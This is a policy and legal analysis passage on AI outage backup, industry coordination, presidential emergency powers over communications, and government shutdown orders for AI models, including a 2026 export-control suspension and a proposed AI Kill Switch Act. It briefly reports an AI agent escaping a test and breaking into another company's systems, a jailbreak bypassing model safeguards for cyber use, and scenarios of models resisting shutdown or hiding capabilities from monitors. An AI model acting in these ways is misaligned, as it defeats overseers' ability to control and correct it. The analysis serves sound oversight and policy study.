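Backup looks extremely reliable if failures are independent. Suppose providers A and B are each down 0.5 percent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. Independent failures would overlap for 13 minutes a year on average. But if B is down during 10 percent of A's downtime, perhaps because they share a supplier, the overlap rises to 4.4 hours, about 20 times as long.

Claude and Grok were both impaired for 2 hours and 46 minutes on September 3, 2026, according to the companies' own times. This overlap shows that the 13-minute estimate is unsafe to rely on unless the hospital has checked for shared suppliers, though one day is not enough to tell how often such overlaps happen.

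Customers can also cause the second failure. If A's users all switch to B at once, B may be overloaded, and the users' software may then switch to a third provider. If users return to A too quickly, they could overload it again, much as reconnecting phones congested AT&T's network in February 2024. Providers need to admit redirected requests gradually, starting with emergency uses.

A hospital's best backup is an AI service with a different model company, data centres and network route from its main one. Complete separation will rarely be possible, because many rival AI companies use the same cloud companies and chip suppliers. A small model on the hospital's own computers could serve as a further backup. It would probably be less capable, but it could keep working without an internet connection as long as the computers have power.

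### How AI companies coordinate now

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the main place where large AI developers share safety information. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to steal them, and dangerous capabilities. They first tried it out among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) credits the agreement with concrete improvements in safety and security at member companies, but does not describe them.

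The agreement does not cover backup during outages. Members may use what they learn to improve their plans for responding to safety and security incidents, but the affected developer's own teams lead the response. An ordinary routing error would probably fall outside the agreement. SpaceXAI, which operates the Memphis computing centre that failed in September, was not among the companies in the trial. The forum wants to add more developers and explore sharing with governments.

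In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that the industry's safety policies focus on preventing disasters and neglect how companies should respond together when prevention fails. He attributes this to economic incentives. A company bears the full cost of standby capacity or a binding plan, while everyone shares the benefits. Companies also prefer to keep their intentions vague, because a published commitment reduces their freedom to bargain with rivals and regulators.

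Mengesha proposes a public registry of plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state what they would do in each, at what threshold they would act and what resources they would use. The registry would be used to check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Companies with good plans might get easier access to government contracts or public computing resources, and those that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond.

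He is mainly concerned with large-scale harm, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control. His method would also suit outages. For example, B could promise to accept up to 5 million tokens a minute from registered hospitals once A had been failing for 15 minutes. If the registry showed that A, C and D were all counting on the same capacity from B, officials would know before an emergency that the plans could not all work.

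The carriers' experience supports part of this argument. They negotiated roaming terms and found contacts in advance because improvising after a storm was too slow. But the MDRI also shows the limits of written plans, since Helene damaged the networks the plans depended on. A registry should therefore require exercises in which providers redirect some real traffic, especially since filing a plan costs much less than keeping chips available.

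### Antitrust limits on cooperation

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A narrow contract to serve another provider's emergency users does not necessarily violate it, and competitors often buy services from one another lawfully. But while planning for backup, providers could reveal prices, spare capacity and future model releases to each other, or use the planning as an excuse to divide up customers. Even a registry open only to its participants would show rivals such details.

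A hospital that chooses and pays for its own backup AI provider largely avoids antitrust risk, because the two providers do not have to agree on anything. A gateway service can arrange backup in the same way for smaller customers. The risk is greater when several providers jointly decide how much capacity to reserve, whom to serve and what to charge. The Frontier Model Forum designed its information sharing to comply with antitrust law, limiting the subjects covered and the permitted uses, but this does not mean every other kind of cooperation is lawful.

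The Defense Production Act's provisions on voluntary agreements offer stronger protection. The government can bring competitors together to plan for a national defence need, which includes some civilian emergencies. The Attorney General must consult the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the approved agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, unless they acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

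FEMA used this method in August 2020 for companies that made and distributed medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. That was about five months after the national emergency began, so AI providers would need an agreement in place before an outage. Unlike the Act's power to put government contracts first, the provisions on voluntary agreements do not lapse when Congress fails to renew the rest.

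An AI agreement could cover a register of emergency users, a limit on reserved capacity and a common signal for starting and ending backup. Each provider could give its capacity figures to the government confidentially and set its own commercial prices. The Act also provides a defence against some breach-of-contract claims if a company broke the contract mainly because it was carrying out an approved agreement in an emergency. That defence could protect B if it made room for A's hospitals by delaying a paying customer's requests.

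## The President's power over communications under Section 706

Mutual aid and priority programs leave carriers in charge of their own networks, but Section 706 lets the President close those networks or take them over in some emergencies. Lawyers often call it section 606, its number in the U.S. Code. Congress wrote it for radios and telephones, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers the internet.

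### What each subsection allows

The U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* contains the full text. The main powers are in subsections (a), (c) and (d).

| Power | Trigger | What the President may do | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority (a) | The US is engaged in a war. He need not issue a proclamation. | Order carriers to put essential defence and security messages first | When the war ends, or earlier if he chooses |
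| Radio (c) | He proclaims a war, a threat of war, a public peril, a disaster or another national emergency, or acts to preserve US neutrality | Suspend or amend FCC rules, close stations and some devices, or let a government department use or control them | No fixed limit |
| Wire (d) | He proclaims a war or threat of war involving the US | Do the same to wire facilities | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress so resolves |

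The radio power therefore requires only a national emergency, while the wire power requires a war or the threat of one. After a severe earthquake, the President could proclaim an emergency and close a mobile phone tower, which is a radio station, but not the fibre-optic cable beside it. To use either power, he must consider it necessary for national security or defence, but the Act leaves that judgment to him. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) points out that the Act also does not define "war" or "national emergency".

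A carrier that obeys a priority order under subsection (a) is immune from civil and criminal liability for favouring some customers. Subsection (b) makes it a crime in wartime to obstruct communications by force or threats of force, and lets the President use the armed forces to prevent such obstruction. The subsection leaves in place two antitrust provisions that protect trade unions.

The government must pay "just compensation" when it uses or controls a facility. The President sets the amount. An owner who rejects it receives 75 percent of it and can sue for more. For example, if the President offers $100 million for the use of a cable network, the owner can take $75 million and sue. If the court values the use at $140 million, the government owes another $65 million. These provisions do not mention compensation for closing a facility, so the owner of a closed station would probably have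 to rely on the Constitution's protection of private property.

Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order under Section 706 faces a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A company faces a fine of up to $5,000, which is trivial for a national carrier, so the threat of prison matters more. The maximum rises to $20,000 and 20 years in prison for someone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

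The President also faces some limits. He cannot make changes to the FCC's rules that the FCC itself has no authority to make. States mostly keep their powers to tax and police communications companies. The director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy can use delegated Section 706 powers only after the President has issued the necessary proclamation.

Congress would probably need to pass an ordinary law to end wire controls early. Section 706 provides for a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President for signature, but the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot normally override executive decisions without giving the President a chance to veto the measure. The main limit on the radio power is the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, as Presidents routinely do. In *Building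 Cyber Walls*, West (2021) counted 35 active emergencies, the oldest dating from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979.

### From the Radio Act to the Cold War

Under the Radio Act of 1912, radio licences allowed the President to seize or close stations in war, public peril or disaster. Woodrow Wilson used this power on April 6, 1917, the day the United States entered the First World War. His order, reproduced in the State Department's *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917), directed the government to take over the stations the Navy needed and allowed the Navy to close the others.

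Wilson had no such power over telephone lines until Congress passed a joint resolution in July 1918. Six days later he proclaimed that the government was taking possession of every telephone and telegraph system in the country and put Postmaster General Albert Burleson in charge. The companies' managers continued to run the systems, and shareholders still received regular dividends.

Burleson also set telephone rates, including those for calls within a single state. South Dakota challenged them, and the Supreme Court sided with the federal government in *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919). The Court held that Wilson could take complete control of the lines and that courts could not review a claim that he had abused this power. The decision still matters because judges have had few occasions since then to consider such powers.

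The 1918 resolution applied only to the First World War. The Communications Act of 1934 gave the President emergency power to seize or close radio stations but not telephone lines. On December 10, 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Franklin Roosevelt delegated the radio power to the Defense Communications Board, a group of officials from the FCC, the Army, the Navy, and the State and Treasury departments. The law professor David Opderbeck notes in *Cybersecurity and Executive Power* (2012) that the order allowed the takeover or closure of a station only if this was essential to national defence and the conduct of the war.

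The Board also wanted power over wires. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) recommended it eight days after Roosevelt's order. The committee's main argument was speed, because the military could not negotiate a contract in an emergency with each of the several thousand independent telephone companies that controlled their own lines. Wire and radio also formed parts of the same routes and could replace one another, so control over only one would be incomplete. The committee stressed that no agency planned to take over communications in general.

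Congress added the power over wire communications on January 26, 1942, and *Executive Order 9089* (Roosevelt, 1942) delegated it to the Board in March. The Board could choose individual facilities, or whole types of facility, for the military and other agencies to use, supervise or close. The companies' own employees would continue to run them unless the Board decided otherwise. Truman abolished the Board in February 1947, and Congress set July 25 of that year as the end of the war for the purposes of Section 706.

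The most recent major change came during the Korean War. The Defense Department feared that enemy aircraft and missiles could home in on American radio signals, so it asked Congress to extend the President's power over radio stations to other devices. According to West, a US Army lawyer, an Air Force general assured senators at the 1951 hearings that the bill was not meant for televisions, police radios or taxi radios. David Smith, who represented radio and television manufacturers, warned that the wording could cover an electric razor or an oil heater. He said everyday devices could not be detected more than a few hundred feet away. His association suggested covering only devices that could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles, and Congress adopted this limit.

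That December, Truman ordered the FCC to plan how to silence radio stations or change their operations if an attack was imminent. The Truman Library's *Executive Order 10312* barred the FCC from controlling what stations broadcast, taking stations over or removing their equipment. Silenced stations were to return to the air as soon as national security allowed. The order remained in force, with amendments, until 1969. Congress has not amended Section 706 since 1951, according to the U.S. Code edition that the government's printer signed in March 2026.

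### Has a President ever used the radio power?

LawAI states that subsection (c) "has never been utilized", which is wrong if delegating the power counts as using it. Roosevelt made the Defense Communications Board the agency through which he would exercise the power, and Truman's 1951 order quotes the subsection and delegates the power to the FCC.

It is harder to show that anyone closed a particular station under subsection (c). A week after Pearl Harbor, the trade magazine Broadcasting (1941) reported the shutdown of 50,000 amateur stations. But a bulletin to radio amateurs, reproduced in *Messages copied from W1AW about WWII*, attributes the suspension to a public notice from the FCC. The closures show how quickly the government could silence private stations, but the FCC might have relied on its ordinary power over licences rather than subsection (c).

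LawAI has better support for calling the use of these powers against AI unprecedented. Presidents have used the radio power for wartime administration and attack planning, but none is known to have used it against a computer network.

### Priority repair by companies that are not common carriers

Section 706 could also widen Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP). Under the TSP rules, the President can use war emergency powers to override the FCC's ordinary authority over common carriers and extend TSP to services from other companies. A private network operator that can now decline to take part might then have to repair a military circuit first.

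The rules cannot create this power, so it has to come from Section 706 itself. The priority power in subsection (a) seems too narrow, because it applies to carriers, which the Act defines as common carriers. The wire power fits better because it covers any facility for wire communication, whoever owns it. In 1941 the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce mentioned thousands of miles of wire owned by companies that were not common carriers and were mainly in other businesses.

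Suppose a retail chain owns a fibre network that also carries a military circuit. After proclaiming a threat of war, the President could put the network under DHS's control, and DHS could decide which circuit to repair first. The President probably could not do this by rewriting the TSP rules alone, because his power to amend FCC rules is no broader than the FCC's.

It is also unclear when such an extension could begin. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934* points out that the FCC defines a "wartime emergency" as an event that permits the President to use his war powers under Section 706. This definition is circular, and because one of those powers applies in disasters, a "wartime emergency" could arguably occur in peacetime.

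### Does Section 706 cover the internet?

The modern dispute began with a cybersecurity bill that Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced in 2010. It would have given the President emergency powers over important networks, which critics called an internet "kill switch". The bill's supporters replied that the President already had one. Opderbeck's *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* quotes a Senate committee report that said Section 706 let the President take over wire communications and "shut a network down". Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, made the same argument in Route Fifty's *President has had 'kill switch' for communications since 1934* (2010).

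The Senate committee was less sure that the President could order anything milder, such as blocking one kind of malicious traffic. It also doubted that he could order a company outside the communications industry, such as an electricity generator, to protect its network. On this reading, the law gives the President a drastic remedy but not the limited ones he would usually need. West notes the irony that fear of presidential power helped defeat a bill that would have limited emergency measures to 30 days, with extensions of up to 120 days if Congress agreed. Its defeat left in place an older power that some people thought was broader.

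Opderbeck's 2012 article called the committee's position "dramatic and unprecedented". He agreed that the phrase "devices capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations" could literally describe anything that runs on electricity. But subsection (c) also refers to FCC rules for those devices, so he took the phrase to mean broadcasting equipment that the government already regulated. His later article discussed net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not interfere with particular content or services. He warned its supporters that if the FCC claimed broad authority over the internet to enforce net neutrality, the President's emergency powers might also grow.

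West argues that Section 706 does not cover the internet. In 1934 Congress chose "stations" over "systems" because power over systems might have let the President close an entire telephone or radio network. In 1951 it excluded everyday devices. She reasons that the internet is a system of everyday devices, so both choices exclude it. She adds that in 2018 the FCC returned internet access to light regulation, which left the President few rules to suspend.

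Her history gives good reason to doubt that Congress intended an internet kill switch, but it doesn't rule out smaller closures. The President's power to close a station does not depend on whether the FCC has rules for him to suspend, and closing enough stations would disable a system. Her evidence also concerns the radio power. She sets the wire power aside mainly because it requires a war or threat of war, which most cyberattacks will not amount to, and because she sees the internet as electronic rather than wire communication. That requirement limits when a President could close an internet cable, but a cable is hard to describe as anything other than a facility for wire communication.

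West also expected courts to defer to the FCC's view of the internet. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, but her conclusion still has support. In January 2025, a federal appeals court ruled, without deferring to the FCC, that internet access is an information service and not a common-carrier service.

This ruling also weakens an argument by Matthew Conaty, a communications researcher who has worked at the FCC and wrote the essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. He worries most about the priority power in subsection (a). If internet providers count as carriers, a wartime President might order them to favour some traffic and so slow down hostile websites, or the data centres that run them. The text, however, allows the President to prioritise essential messages, not to penalise unwelcome ones. Giving a military message priority would barely affect anyone else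 on a network with spare capacity, but it could do real harm on a congested one, where a President who declared nearly all traffic except one website's essential would come close to censorship.

Two people who have led the FCC also raised concerns about Section 706 in 2020. Jessica Rosenworcel, then a commissioner and later chair, noted that it does not require the President to notify Congress in advance. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman, warned that a President might claim a national security threat in order to shut down the internet.

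A shutdown would raise constitutional problems even if Section 706 allowed it. West considers the First Amendment the strongest defence against a shutdown. Courts would also apply the test from *Youngstown*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills. The President's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he acts against its will. The Senate committee's reading would put his power to order a shutdown in the strongest category, while West puts it near the weakest.

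Section 706 is best read as allowing the President to close particular internet cables during a war or threat of war, and particular mobile towers during any proclaimed national emergency. A nationwide shutdown would be much more open to challenge, but a court might take days to stop it, and by then the protest or election that prompted the order could be over.

### Could the President use it on an AI service?

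The President could cut people off from an AI service even without power over the company that runs it. In a proclaimed emergency, he could close a city's mobile towers. Residents who use a chatbot over the mobile network would lose access, while an office with a wired connection would not. The order would also stop mobile calls, including calls to 911, so it would be a crude way to control AI. To stop or take over a single model, he would need to show that Section 706 covers AI companies' own equipment.

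#### A data centre as a wire facility

The Act defines wire communication as sending signals by cable, including the facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". A data centre receives requests and returns answers over cables. A government lawyer could therefore argue that the whole building is a wire facility. That reading would let a government department use "its apparatus and equipment", perhaps including the chips that run the model.

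The argument against treating a whole AI data centre as a facility for wire communication is stronger than the argument for it, because the data centre composes replies instead of only passing messages on. The FCC has long distinguished basic transmission from "enhanced services", in which a computer acts on the content of a customer's information, as an AI model does. A court could easily treat the building's cables and routers as wire communication facilities and exclude the chips that run the model.

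That would still let the President cut off outside access to the model by closing the routers, though the model would keep running. The company could send requests to its other data centres, so he would have to close the connections at every site. Cloud data centres also serve many unrelated customers, possibly including hospitals or banks. Closing the routers would not give the government the model. Above all, he could use the wire power only during a war or threat of war.

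#### A server as a radio device

The radio power is easier to trigger, but its definition of a device fits AI poorly. The President can close a device only if it can emit radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles. A server chip running at 3 gigahertz meets the frequency condition, as do laptops and many household appliances.

The navigation condition is much harder to meet. The FCC's emission limit for commercial computing equipment restricts a server to less than about a millionth of a watt at any one frequency in the gigahertz range. A large AM radio station broadcasts at 50,000 watts. Thousands of servers emit more in total, but the walls of a data centre absorb much of it, and the building's address is usually available to an enemy anyway.

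LawAI suggests another reading of the navigation condition, under which the President could conceivably close or seize computers that run "AI systems capable of aiding navigation". An example would be a model that guides a drone by comparing camera images with a map. The model's answer would be the navigational aid, regardless of the server's radio emissions. The Act's wording allows this reading, but its legislative history weighs against it. Congress was worried about signals that enemy bombers could follow, and the general who defended the bill said that a device had to be both radiating and useful for homing.

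A satellite dish at a data centre would be simpler to close, because a dish that transmits is a radio station and Truman's 1951 order applied the five-mile condition only to other devices. But closing the dish would matter little if the data centre also had fibre connections.

The President could also try to use his power over the FCC's rules, since servers must comply with its limits on radio emissions. Tightening those limits until no server could meet them would in effect ban servers. But he would have to show that the FCC itself could lawfully make such a rule, and a court would probably see it as a pretext.

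LawAI considers Section 706 unlikely to be used to oversee AI because courts might not apply it to AI systems, and that assessment seems right. In June 2026 the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline, so no court has had to decide whether Section 706 applies to AI systems.

### Proposals to limit the power

Congress has long worried about such powers. *Senate Report 93-549*, from 1973, found that emergency proclamations had activated 470 provisions of federal law, and listed control of all communication among the powers this gave the President. The National Emergencies Act later set rules for declaring and renewing emergencies but left Section 706 unchanged.

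Representative Anna Eshoo's Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act of 2020, which did not become law, would have amended Section 706 to limit shutdowns to imminent and specific threats to human life or national security. The President would have had to notify congressional leaders, and a shutdown would have ended unless Congress approved it soon afterwards. Under Section 706 as it stands, a closure continues until the President or Congress acts to end it.

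Conaty would define "war" by reference to the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that limits military action without Congress's approval. He would borrow two protections from other parts of the Communications Act: a ban on interfering with free speech and a fast route to the federal appeals court in Washington. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Century-Old Law Could Result in Concerning Executive Control Over Mass Communications* reports that he also wants strict time limits and a clearer definition of "national emergency".

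Other proposals would make the power more precise. Opderbeck recommends varying the President's authority by network layer and type of measure, so that blocking malicious traffic would not need the same justification as disconnecting a network. West prefers a national quarantine program that could isolate infected computers during a major cyberattack. Either approach would address the Senate committee's complaint that the President may be able to close a network but not take a smaller step. Opderbeck's approach would also suit AI, where suspending one account does far less damage than closing a data centre.

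The case for keeping the power broad has changed little since 1941. The House committee argued that nobody could predict wartime needs and that the government might have no time to negotiate. The possibility of a fast-moving cyberattack strengthens both arguments. Congress might also struggle to approve an order if the attack had cut off its members' communications. Detailed definitions also go out of date. The five-mile test made sense for enemy bombers in 1951 but is nearly useless for deciding what a President may do to a server.

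These are good reasons to let a President act first and to avoid listing particular technologies, but they do not justify a closure with no fixed end. A law could allow immediate action against any communications facility that an attacker was using, require notice to Congress within a day, and end the order after a week unless Congress extended it. If an attack prevented Congress from meeting, the deadline could run from the day its members were able to vote.

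## Orders to switch a service off, from mobile networks to AI models

The government has ways besides Section 706 to close a service in a crisis. Mobile carriers have a voluntary plan, Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303), for cutting service when someone might use a phone to set off a bomb. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two AI models. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced a month later, would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order an AI company to restrict or shut down a model.

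| Step | SOP 303 | Order of June 12, 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | State homeland security advisers or DHS's operations centre | Nobody has to, though a company's warning prompted this order | Nobody has to, though companies must report incidents |
| Who decides | The same officials, subject to a check | The Commerce Secretary | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials |
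| How the recipient knows the order is real | The National Coordinating Center verifies the request | A letter signed by the Secretary | No procedure |
| What stops | Mobile service in one tunnel or a whole metropolitan area | Foreign nationals' use of two models, and in practice everyone's | Anything from one account to a whole model |
| Who gets a warning | Carriers, through the center | Anthropic, the same day | Users, "to the extent practicable", after the order |
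| How service returns | A similar check, then restoration | Commerce grants an exemption or lifts the order | No procedure |
| Who reviews | Courts, if someone sues | Courts, on narrow grounds | DHS, and a federal appeals court |

### Cutting mobile service in a crisis

After suicide bombers attacked London's transport system on July 7, 2005, authorities in New York cut mobile service in several road tunnels in case someone tried to set off a bomb there by phone. They warned neither the carriers nor the public. In March 2006, the National Communications System approved SOP 303 so that future shutdowns would follow a common procedure.

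Suppose police find a suspected radio-controlled bomb in a tunnel. The state's homeland security adviser decides that mobile service should stop and contacts the National Coordinating Center. Its staff ask the adviser a fixed series of questions to establish that a shutdown is necessary, then arrange it with the carriers. They follow a similar process to restore service once the danger has passed. Vice's *Homeland Security Must Disclose When It Can Shut Down Cell Phone Networks* quotes a 2009 government report that gives the power to decide on a shutdown to state advisers, their designees and DHS's operations center.

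Using one center helps because an engineer on a night shift cannot easily verify that a caller is a state official. The shutdown also has to cover every carrier, since a bomb connected to any network still running could still go off. However, the procedure is voluntary, according to the legal research site Midpage (2015), so the government would need some other power to force a carrier that refused.

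Shutting down mobile service in a tunnel stops drivers from calling 911 and also blocks officials' priority calls. It doesn't prevent every bombing, either. The 2004 Madrid train bombers set off their bombs with phone alarms, which don't need a network.

Officials can also cut service for worse reasons. In August 2011 San Francisco's transit agency, BART, turned off mobile service in some of its stations to disrupt a protest. BART controlled the underground equipment, so it could do this without the center's help and without having to answer the center's questions. California has since passed a law that generally requires officials to get a court order before interrupting communications.

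### The lawsuit over SOP 303

The BART shutdown led the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, to request SOP 303 and its list of questions in July 2012. DHS first replied that it could find no such records. After EPIC appealed, DHS found the document but withheld most of the text, arguing that someone who knew the procedure could impersonate an official and get past the verification steps. EPIC's court brief, *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff’s Opposition to Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, argues that the power to close a whole network threatens free speech and public safety.

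In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*, district judge Boasberg (2013) ruled for EPIC. DHS had relied on an exemption for law enforcement techniques, but he held that it covered investigations and prosecutions, not the prevention of bombings. A second exemption protects information that could endanger "any individual". Boasberg thought DHS had to identify the people at risk with some precision, and that people who might someday be near a bomb were too broad a group because they could include anyone in the country.

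The federal appeals court in Washington reversed him in 2015. It held that DHS did not have to identify the people who would be in danger, but told the lower court to check whether DHS could release any parts of the document (Justia, *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS*, 2015). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016, and EPIC had obtained some portions of the document by that July, according to its page *Internet Kill Switch*.

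DHS had a good reason to hide phone numbers and verification steps, because an impostor could use them. The case for hiding the grounds for a shutdown is much weaker. A bomber gains little from knowing how strong the evidence must be before officials close a city's network, but legislators need to know this to judge the shutdown power. Officials could publish the criteria for an AI shutdown and keep only the means of verification secret.

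### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In it, the department told the company to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic. The letter gave no details of the national security concern. Within hours Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone, while its other models kept working.

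The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs an export licence for a particular activity. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that it does not publish them. Unlike those letters, which concerned particular buyers, this one covered every foreign national. It required a licence and did not ban access outright, but Anthropic had no licence, so the immediate effect was the same as a ban.

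An order about foreign nationals also cut off Americans' access to the models because an AI provider does not normally know its users' citizenship. It may have an email address, a payment card and an approximate location, but these don't distinguish a French citizen in Chicago from her American colleague, who may use the same company account. Anthropic said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

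SOP 303 avoids this problem by cutting service in a particular place, which a carrier can do because each base station covers a known area. AI providers can cut off an account, a model or a type of request, and to some extent a country. A shutdown order works as intended only if the provider's systems can separate what it covers from everything else.

### Losses and restoration

Users had no warning. Fable 5 had been available for only three days (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built the model into its platform and said that each day without it eroded the company's ability to survive. Legion sued the government on June 23 and planned to seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). Its claims of harm are allegations, and three days is a short time to come to depend on a model. But a company that had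 spent those days rebuilding its product around Fable 5 would have had to undo the work.

Cyber defenders lost a tool they could use to find flaws before attackers did. Critics quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The government partly conceded the point on June 26, when a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approved American organisations operated and defended critical infrastructure.

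The exemption worked like priority restoration, in that selected defenders could get Mythos 5 back after two weeks while Fable 5's users had to wait longer. But nobody had ranked the users in advance, so a hospital could not have known whether it would be on the list. Anthropic announced on June 30 that Commerce had lifted the controls and that it would begin restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). By then, Fable 5 had been unavailable for about 19 days.

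### The government's reasons and Anthropic's

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that the administration imposed the controls only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also said the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

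Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The company said no provider could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that companies could hardly release any advanced model if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall.

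R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that a researcher who reviewed the findings supported Anthropic and described the questions as ones "normal defenders would ask AI". There may have been another reason for the order. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue with it.

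Anthropic made the stronger public argument, mainly because it described the evidence while the government described only its conclusion. But defensive and offensive work overlap, because the same answer can help someone fix a flaw or exploit it. The restoration of service does not show who was right either, since the government may have decided that the danger was small, or Anthropic may have satisfied it by improving the safeguards.

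### Does export law reach a running model?

Rozenshtein considered the order legally plausible and distinguished three things the government might have been controlling. Export law most clearly covers a model's weights, but ordinary customers never receive them. It may also cover dangerous outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, because the rules define technology broadly enough to include some information. The government's case is weakest if it treats any use of the model as an export.

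The order seems to depend on that weakest case. For years Commerce advised companies that giving foreigners remote access to software was not an export if the foreigners did not receive the underlying code or technology. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

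The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The rule might justify keeping Mythos 5 from particular users, but applying it to a Canadian paralegal is a stretch. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the company sued, so an injunction would have changed little.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

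Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing, at cloud prices, to develop. It applies only if the operator offers the system to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* expected few companies to reach that revenue figure. DHS, through CISA, would update these definitions every year.

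Read literally, the revenue test would exempt a new model until the following year. A model released in June 2026, for example, earned nothing in 2025. Fable 5 would therefore have been exempt when the government decided it was dangerous. CISA could correct this by counting revenue from a company's earlier models, but Congress would do better to fix it in the bill.

DHS could issue an emergency order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

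- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

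A narrow jailbreak would probably not qualify, because a person who tricks a model into finding software flaws has not lost control of it. The bill would therefore have given the government no clear power to issue the June order. It also would not repeal the export rules, so Commerce could send another letter.

### From one account to a full shutdown

Companies would have to be able to stop a system from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), also mentions throttling, or slowing the system. In the bill, throttling is one of several milder steps that CISA must consider when it writes the rules. Others are disabling one capability and moving users to a backup or an earlier version. CISA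 must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The milder steps matter because officials will seldom be certain that an incident is real. Suppose a rogue agent would do $100 million of damage an hour. A full shutdown would prevent all of it but cost other users $20 million an hour. Suspending the suspicious accounts would prevent $80 million and cost only $100,000. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the expected net benefits per hour, in millions of dollars, are

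full shutdown = 100p − 20

suspension = 80p − 0.1.

The full shutdown is better only if p exceeds 99.5 percent. The figures are invented, and the result would change if suspension stopped much less of the damage. But while the facts are unclear, a small step that is fairly effective can easily be better than a drastic one. The bill requires an order to be "proportionate", which tends to favor the smaller step but leaves the calculation to DHS.

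After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which CISA would then verify. Defying the order could cost $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million. The larger fine is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that just meets the revenue test, but about 15 percent of daily revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

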